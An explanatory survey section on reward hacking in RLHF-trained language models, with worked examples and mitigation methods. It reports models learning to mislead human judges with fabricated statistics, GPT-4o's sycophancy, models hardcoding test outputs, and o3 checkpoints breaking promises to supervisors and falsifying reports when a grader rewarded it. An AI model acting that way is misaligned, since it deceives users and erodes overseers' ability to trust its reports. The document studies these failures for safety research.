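Tone is harder to check because it can mislead the judges as well as the reward model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and measured four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluators' top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in its Marketplace tests. These results are consistent with errors by the judges, but the ratings may also have risen because the answers improved in other ways.

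A task with right and wrong answers gives a clearer test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They trained the model separately against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

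The judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The reward in that task came from passing the two simplest available tests, not from a learned model.

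In all three settings, human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this kind of question | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of a program | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

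The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. With the first reward model, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

Judges of the passage questions used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. The effect was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model.

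The judges' comments suggest why they were misled. Before training, the model often argued inconsistently for wrong answers, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

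As a check, the team trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to be responsible. The results don't show whether a policy represents what its judges favour, which a later section discusses.

The programming task shows the effect of closely copying a hurried judge, although it is not evidence about reward models. In a pilot study, the students had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, and the team designed the reward to resemble these checks. The reward predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Training against it still produced faulty programs that passed the students' own tests more often.

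### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as the unintended outcome of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code. They found that the reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story the question was about. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

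The policy also lacked information, because the software cut each story off after 482 tokens. About 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. In the re-run of the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The policy had little room to improve its accuracy, though it could still improve its arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. This time they gave the full story to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

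They conclude that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking in the original training, but their follow-up run doesn't support such a strong claim. When they removed the information again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. Missing information therefore can't be the only cause of the original fall. A policy can also become better at defending its wrong answers while its accuracy stays at 50%, but the team didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have found the arguments in the follow-up more convincing.

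*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply that cutting off long inputs is common in reinforcement-learning software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources.

The second argument is reasonable for some tasks, since a labeler may well approve a legal or medical answer without reading its sources. But the original paper didn't mention the missing passages, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally provide them. The human results still show that a policy trained to satisfy a poorly informed scorer can mislead people, though not how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. The programming result is less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut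 short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

### Agreement with the user and the GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can encourage a model to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products, through feedback from users rather than hired annotators. Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own ideas and decisions, so they have more reason to reward agreement.

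The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

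In the second account, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. New answers written during training have no votes, so the signal presumably came from a model that predicted them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

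Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6 points. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

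The users in the trial apparently liked the updated model, so the vote-based signal may have predicted their approval quite accurately. In that case, much of the error lay in the judgements, because a quick vote records how an answer feels at the time, not whether the advice turns out well. Some of the fault also lay with OpenAI, which decided how much weight to give the votes.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

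The case involved real users of a product with about 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, the results of the user trial or a measure of how much more sycophantic the model became, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from the votes. A controlled comparison would require training the same model with and without the vote-based signal, then asking people to judge both versions after using them for some time.

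System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, now cover sycophancy too. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes it in the alignment assessment and reports low rates of undesirable behaviour overall. Such assessments can show whether a finished model flatters people, but tracing the flattery to a reward model or its judges would also require the scores used in training and the human choices behind them.

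## Keeping the score informative as the policy changes

A reward model's score is most reliable for answers like those its judges compared, but training moves the policy toward other answers. Developers can limit that shift, lower the scores they have reason to doubt, collect new comparisons during training, or change how the reward model produces its score.

### Penalties and early stopping

The usual precaution is the KL penalty. In the three-answer example, each value of β corresponds to a point on the earlier curve of true reward, so no value can exceed the curve's peak of 1.69. Training that followed the same curve without a penalty could reach the same policy by stopping at the right time. Gao and colleagues found much the same in real training, where a penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

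The score is still rising when the answers start to get worse, so a developer needs other information to decide when to stop training early. They can save copies of the policy during training, have people compare the copies' answers and keep the best copy. Stopping at a fixed KL divergence takes less work, but the right divergence differs between reward models, and the theory relating it to the number of comparisons doesn't give a usable value.

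A penalty can still prevent a large drop in true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best of several KL penalties raised it to 16.81. The main results include no unpenalised run that was stopped early, so they don't show whether the penalty worked better than early stopping would have.

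### A heavier penalty on rare answers

When training makes an answer 100 times as common, the KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6. The chi-squared divergence counts the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

An earlier section compared two policies that were both 0.73 nats from the reference policy. One gave the overrated answer C 10% of the time, and the other gave B about 96% of the time and never gave C. The first policy has a chi-squared divergence of 10.9 and the second has 1.3, and C accounts for nearly all of the difference.

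Chi-squared divergence is useful here because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Let e(y) be the error in an answer's score. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^2]}$$

A reward model with small errors on the reference policy's answers therefore has small average errors on the new policy's answers too, as long as the chi-squared divergence is small. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of a rare faulty answer that scores 1,000 points too high, a move with a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats adds almost 10 points of error to the average score, while its chi-squared divergence is 0.98.

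Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related limit for the true reward. Write Δ for the change in an average between the reference policy and the new one, σ for a standard deviation under the reference policy, and ρ for the correlation between score and true reward under the reference policy. If ρ is positive, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{score}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

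In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.97 because C is so rare, even though the reward model ranks only one of the three pairs correctly. For the policy that gives C 10% of the time, the formula guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.25. The policy that never gives C is guaranteed at least 0.42 and gains 0.56. Outside a worked example, a developer would have to estimate ρ, because nobody observes the true reward.

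Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also recommend chi-squared divergence. If the penalty is β/2 times the divergence, the best policy for a prompt is

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; 1 + \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If all scores lie within a range of 10 points and β is 1, a chi-squared penalty lets an answer become at most 11 times as common. A KL penalty allows a factor of up to about 22,000.

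| β | Share of C, KL penalty | True reward | Share of C, chi-squared penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.62 | 0.4% | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.64 | 0.6% | 1.87 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.24 | 1.0% | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 2.2% | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 20% | 1.60 |

The same β doesn't make both penalties equally strict, so the fairest comparison is between their best results at any β. Those are 1.69 for the KL penalty and 1.99 for the chi-squared penalty, out of a possible 2. A badly chosen β also does much less harm under the chi-squared penalty. But C still takes over as β falls, and once β reaches 0.002 the policy produces only C.

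The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty looks smaller in real training. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.07 and 0.27 respectively, so the chi-squared results were more consistent, but the difference in reward could be due to chance. The team also found that policies could exploit the larger reward model that supplied the "true reward" under enough optimisation pressure, so this measure was imperfect too.

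Huang, Zhan and colleagues build the idea into direct preference optimisation by changing one line of the method. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy whose answers the comparisons cover well. The guarantee contains a factor of e²ᴿ, where R is the range of the true rewards. When R is 10, this factor is about 500 million. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one answer is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

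Best-of-n sampling can use the same formula. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes drawing many answers and choosing one using the chi-squared probabilities, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The number of answers and the strength of selection can then be set separately, and the paper proves that drawing more answers doesn't make the result worse. With β at 0.5 in the three-answer example, this method would return C about 0.6% of the time even with very many draws, while best-of-1,024 returns it 64% of the time.

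### Faults that staying close doesn't fix

A chi-squared penalty holds back every rare answer, including excellent ones, and does little about faults in common answers. In the earlier example of hurried labelers, KL-penalised training raised a confident wrong answer from 50% to 98%, and training with a chi-squared penalty at the same β would raise it to 100%.

Both penalties also measure the policy's distance from the reference policy, which can differ from its distance from the reward model's training data. In the theory of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, the reference policy generated the answers that people compared. But developers who download a public reward model often use one trained on other models' answers. Their policy can then stay close to the reference policy and still generate answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

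In tasks with many steps, small changes to each action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulation of insulin dosing with a faulty reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. Penalising changes in individual doses kept each dose close to normal, but the patients' glucose levels still drifted far outside the healthy range. With a chi-squared penalty on doses, the true reward was −74.8 thousand, slightly below the starting policy's −72.6 thousand. A chi-squared penalty on the combined distribution of glucose states and doses raised it to −47.6 thousand. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models trained on long conversations or tool use.

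### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Training can use their average score, or subtract a penalty from that average when the scores differ. Suppose five reward models score answer C at 4, 1, 0, 3 and 2, and all score answer B close to 2. Both answers average about 2, but the scores for C have a standard deviation of 1.4. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average leaves C at 0.6 and B near 2.

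In 2023, Coste and colleagues used ensembles of reward models to reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members often share errors. For example, every member could learn to reward longer responses.

Simple statistics show how much this matters. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation c. The error of the average of k members has variance

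$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With c at 0.8, an ensemble of five has 84% of a single model's error variance, and adding more members can't bring it below 80%. Disagreement between members is also a poor warning of error, because it reflects only the 20% of error variance they don't share, so it doesn't show up when all five overrate C equally.

### Optimising for the worst case

Robust optimisation means assuming that the scores could be wrong by a limited amount and preparing for the worst case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two definitions of "worst". For a single prompt, they allow the true rewards to differ from the scores by at most δ in total across all answers.

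The standard method maximises the lowest possible true reward. The worst case takes the whole δ off the policy's most common answer, so the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \delta \max_y \pi(y)$$

Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimise the largest possible regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same true rewards. The worst case then adds δ to a single answer that the policy gives too rarely, so their method maximises

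$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \max_y\,\big(r(y) - \delta\,\pi(y)\big)$$

With scores of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C and δ at 3, the standard method gives B and C 50% each, while the regret method gives B 17% and C 83%. C's true reward is 0, so the average true reward is 0.33 with the regret method and 1 with the standard method. If C's true reward were 4, matching its score, the regret method would average 3.67 and the standard method 3.

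Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret method does at least as well as the standard one whenever the reward model ranks all answers correctly. But in that case, choosing the highest-scoring answer would be better still. They have therefore shown that the regret method loses less to unnecessary caution, but not that it protects better against a wrong ranking.

Neither formula uses the reference policy, and for very large δ the regret method would give every possible string, including gibberish, the same probability. The practical algorithm uses only answers that the policy writes. Before each GRPO update, it adds a bonus to the scores. The bonus is largest for answers with a high score and a low probability relative to the rest of their group. In the full version, δ grows as the policy moves away from where it started.

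The team tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, as an improvement over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold reward | KL divergence at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
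| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Standard robust method | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Regret method, bonus for one answer per group | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Regret method, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Both ensembles and the standard robust method did worse than ordinary PPO. Only the full regret method beat GRPO, and it had an advantage because the team used the gold reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings. A developer would also need something like the gold model to tell when performance peaks, since every method could get worse with further training.

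The bonus depends only on the scores and the policy's own probabilities, so it adds no information about which scores are wrong. Part of the improvement may come from the bonus keeping the policy's answers varied for longer.

### New comparisons during training

A reward model can't learn that C is bad from comparisons that rarely include it. Among 1,000 random pairs of answers from the reference policy, only about two compare C with a different answer. After KL-penalised training with β at 0.5, the policy gives C 10% of the time, and about 183 of 1,000 pairs compare C with a different answer. If people judge those pairs and the developer retrains the reward model on them, C's score should fall below B's, and further training will then move the policy toward B.

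This approach suits the policy gradient, which uses only the scores of answers that the current policy writes. A reward model therefore doesn't have to be right about all possible text, as long as someone rechecks it when the policy's answers change.

Collecting new comparisons in every round takes a lot of labelling. A team that collects 30,000 per round needs 150,000 for five rounds, and training has to wait for the judges. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call gathering such feedback costly and often impractical. But comparisons of current answers can be more useful than older comparisons, as they were in Asghari and colleagues' simulation.

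Each round may also need more judgements than the last, because better policies tend to write answers that are harder to tell apart. It takes about 100 judgements to distinguish a 60% preference for one answer from an even split, and about 2,400 to distinguish a 52% preference.

New comparisons correct the reward model's errors but not those of the judges making the comparisons. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that policies and the systems that evaluate them often adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. Better-informed judges, or more time for each judgement, would help more than another round of comparisons under the same conditions.

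### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues try to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the answer. They found that answers people judged alike tended to have more similar hidden states than answers people judged differently, especially in the later layers.

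At each training step, R2M extracts information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The reward model's representation has most of the weight early in training and less later. After each policy update, R2M also updates the small part of the reward model that processes the hidden states and produces the score. The rest of the network stays unchanged, so the updates take little enough compute to run continuously.

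For these updates, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and treats them as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, to counter the low reward variance that occurs when a policy's answers become similar.

The team tested the finished policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, ordinary RLOO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.4%, and RLOO with R2M reached 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. When the team replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval result fell to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

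Updating a reward model on its own rankings can also make results worse. In the summarisation test, a version that updated the scoring layer without using the hidden states had a win rate of 66.9%, more than 8 points below ordinary RLOO. The three-answer example suggests why. C has the highest score in every group that includes it, so the update treats it as the preferred answer and can increase its lead.

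R2M can avoid this only if the mistake is detectable from the hidden states. In the Llama experiment, the reward model's accuracy on preference test pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, which is encouraging. But R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy than RLOO did. The win rates were measured on finished policies, so they don't show whether quality would hold under much stronger optimisation.

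### Centring and bounding the score

Centring a score means subtracting a baseline from it, such as the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This alone doesn't change the average policy gradient, but it matters if a developer then limits the range of the scores, because the baseline determines which differences between scores shrink most.

One way to limit the score is to apply the logistic function to its difference from the reference answer's score. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. If B is the reference answer, the scores of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C become 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88. With this change, the highest true reward that KL-penalised training can reach at any β rises slightly, from 1.69 to 1.74.

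Bounding helps more when an error is extreme. If the reward model scored C at 10, the highest true reward would be 1.46 with the original scores and 1.67 with the bounded ones. C would have the top score in both cases, so strong enough optimisation would still choose it, and best-of-n would behave the same with either set of scores.

The limit also shrinks real differences between very good answers. Answers that score 5 and 6 points above the reference answer end up at 0.993 and 0.998. This gap is so small that training hardly distinguishes between them, which is again the problem of low reward variance.

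### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reasoning reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a score, so it can work through a calculation or compare a claim with a source. This could reduce errors that come from judging length or tone instead of content. It also takes much more compute. If the reward model writes 500 tokens about each 500-token answer, it generates as much text as the policy it is training.

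Tests from 2025 and 2026 don't establish that reasoning reward models resist overoptimisation. In *RM-R1*, larger reward models judged answers better, but this doesn't show that they are harder to overoptimise when a policy is trained against them. The results in *R-Align* suggest that a reward model can reach the right verdict for reasons that mislead a policy.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of judge, and increasing the reward model's size brought slightly smaller gains when it reasoned first. They compared rates of improvement rather than the quality reached at a given size, but their results give no sign that reasoning makes a larger reward model more valuable.

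A written assessment also gives a policy something new to exploit. An answer with a persuasive but false argument might lead the reward model to repeat that argument in its reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a language model's judgements can learn to satisfy that judge's biases. A direct test would be to train an ordinary and a reasoning reward model on the same comparisons, optimise a policy against each well past its peak, and have careful human judges assess the answers along the way.

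### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | The policy moves too far from the reference policy | True reward of 16.81 with a penalty and 9.16 without, in Laidlaw and colleagues | Restrains good and bad changes alike, and someone has to choose the limit |
| Chi-squared penalty | Rare answers with scores that are too high | 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL, in the same experiment | Faults in common answers, and excellent answers that are rare |
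| Ensembles | Errors that differ between reward models | Peak gold reward of 0.94 to 1.00, below PPO's 1.20, in Wang, Liu and Blanchet | Errors that all members share |
| Regret-based robust optimisation | Too much trust in the scores, or too much caution | Peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with GRPO's 1.27, in the same experiment | Wrong rankings, and tests only on a small policy |
| New comparisons during training | Answers that the old comparisons didn't cover | Under 20,000 comparisons matched 200,000 older ones, in Asghari and colleagues' simulation | The cost of labels, and the judges' own errors |
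| R2M | A reward model that falls behind the policy | Win rate of 34.5%, compared with 28.4% for RLOO, in Huang, Xia and colleagues | Learns from its own rankings, including wrong ones |
| Bounded scores | Extreme scores | Best true reward of 1.67 instead of 1.46 in a worked example | Wrong rankings, and small gaps between very good answers |
| Reasoning reward models | Judging style instead of content | Better predictions when the reasons are checked, in *R-Align* | No clear evidence of resistance to overoptimisation |

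## Whether the trained policy pursues the goal or the score

The remedies in the previous section change which answers score well or how far the policy can move toward them, but they don't establish what the policy has learned by the end of training. A policy that supports its answers with references might do so from habit, because it represents what readers want, or because it represents what scores well. Which explanation is correct affects what the policy does in situations that training didn't cover.

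### Three policies that can look the same

Suppose people like answers with references, the reward model scores such answers highly, and training has produced a policy that adds references. A habit policy adds them whenever a prompt resembles those where references scored well. A reader-directed policy adds them because it represents readers as wanting them. A scorer-directed policy adds them because it represents the scorer as giving higher scores to answers that have them.

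| Situation, as the policy understands it | Habit policy | Reader-directed policy | Scorer-directed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and the scorer both favour references | Adds them | Adds them | Adds them |
| The reader doesn't want references, but the scorer still favours them | Adds them | Leaves them out | Adds them |
| Readers still want references, but the scorer now marks them down | Adds them | Adds them | Leaves them out |

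If every training prompt is like the first row, all three policies write the same answers and get the same scores, so the scores can't favour one of them. The other two rows are enough to tell any two of the policies apart.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. The two behaviours had looked the same during training.

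A real network can combine all three. It can also represent what the scorer rewards without acting on it, as a student can know what an examiner likes and ignore it.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the claim, often made in textbooks, that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise its reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training won't usually produce one, roughly for the following reasons.

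1. Reward changes the policy's weights. In the policy gradient, it only determines how strongly an update makes an action more or less likely.
2. The policy doesn't have to perceive the reward for this to work, because the training software applies the update from outside.
3. What an update strengthens depends on what the network was already computing when it acted. Turner imagines a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens computations about those.
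4. The robot can therefore become very good at tidying without any drive toward reward. If it later works out that a button delivers the reward, it has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it tidies, training selects for tidying as strongly as for reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't primarily pursue it.

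Some theorems guarantee convergence to the highest-reward policy, but they assume the agent explores far more than any real agent does. A robot that already has the goal of tidying might even avoid the reward button, since pressing it could train the robot to pursue a different goal.

The first two steps are facts about the algorithm, and they hold for RLHF, where the reward model's score appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They show that a policy doesn't need to pursue its score. Turner's stronger prediction, that trained agents won't primarily value reward, depends on the third step, an empirical claim about what networks compute. He limited the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and said he hadn't yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

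### A policy can infer what it can't see

Pretraining weakens the argument, because a language model learns about reinforcement learning, reward models and the habits of human raters before it receives its first score. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and updates can strengthen them.

In a later post on his TurnTrout website, Turner accepts this and withdraws one of his original arguments, that an agent wouldn't know about reward early enough for it to become the agent's main goal. He also thinks a model might pick up the stereotype of a reward-obsessed AI from its training text and act it out. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

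In the game of "warmer, colder", such a policy is like a searcher who has never seen the thimble but has read a lot about where people hide thimbles and what mistakes callers make.

### Does modelling the scorer pay?

Paul Christiano, the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, objected to Turner's essay in its comments. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select for that way of choosing.

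Suppose the scorer agrees with readers on 90% of prompts and, on the other 10%, gives one extra point to an answer that readers like less. A scorer-directed strategy then earns an average of 0.1 points more per prompt than a reader-directed one. If a policy uses each strategy half the time, their average advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. This difference is small, but it always pushes the policy towards the scorer-directed strategy.

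However, a policy can get the same score through habits. If the reward model overrates length or agreement, training can simply make long or agreeable answers more common. Representing the reward model helps the policy only when the reward model's preferences depend on details that no simple habit covers, or when the policy faces a new kind of task.

The policy also has to try a strategy aimed at the scorer before training can strengthen it. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, points out that if reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, the agent may come to value the task, the reward or both. Richard Ngo adds that because exploration is incomplete, an agent may learn goals other than reward before training converges.

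Lukas Finnveden finds this less convincing for human feedback. Ratings always differ a little from any other sensible target, so a policy could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest. Byrnes replies that other pressures might outweigh a slight gain. In RLHF, the KL penalty could be one such pressure, because it favours behaviour that was already common in the reference policy.

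The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms predict future reward and plan to get it. A policy gradient could also, in principle, train a network that does such planning internally. Experiments are needed to determine whether RLHF produces such a network.

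### Gaming the task or seeking the reward

Models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by hardcoding the outputs a test checks for. Turner doesn't count this as evidence against his view. He distinguishes specification gaming (finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring result) from reward optimisation (trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake). He thinks nearly everything people have observed so far is specification gaming.

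As support, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to modify its own reward function. By his account, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Written reasoning that mentions reward also doesn't establish whether a model pursues the goal or the score. According to Turner, a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward in itself.

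His prediction would be wrong if someone published a system that chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, had learned to do so through standard reinforcement learning, and tried to influence the reward signal.

This standard is demanding, and a policy could cause trouble without meeting it. A policy might work out what its reward model favours and write that, against its readers' interests. It would then be scorer-directed even if it never tried to alter a score.

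### Changing what a model believes about its grader

According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained models on synthetic documents to instil beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then generalised to behave accordingly. This is evidence that a model can turn a written description of a scorer into behaviour. But the experimenters supplied the description, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would give a policy such knowledge or a reason to use it.

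Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used the same technique to measure whose preferences a model already follows. They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a comprehension (a compact expression that does the same job). They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

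If they had changed only the grader's preference, a reader-directed model might have assumed that users agreed with the grader. Setting the two against each other prevents this. With R for the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, and logit(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)), the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers them}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer them})$$

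The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it acts purely from habit. A gap of zero can also mean that the model didn't recall the documents during the task.

The team checked the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified which of these each model was trained to please. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tests.

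They then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column applies the same formula to the two rates.

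| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents. Documents in which the leadership wanted honesty but the grader rewarded completion therefore made little difference, whereas documents in which the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. A second test, on falsifying reports, had similar results.

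Fixed habits don't easily explain these results, because the same checkpoint behaved very differently depending on what it believed about the grader. However, the evidence for a trend comes from only one training run, and the team had to revise the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

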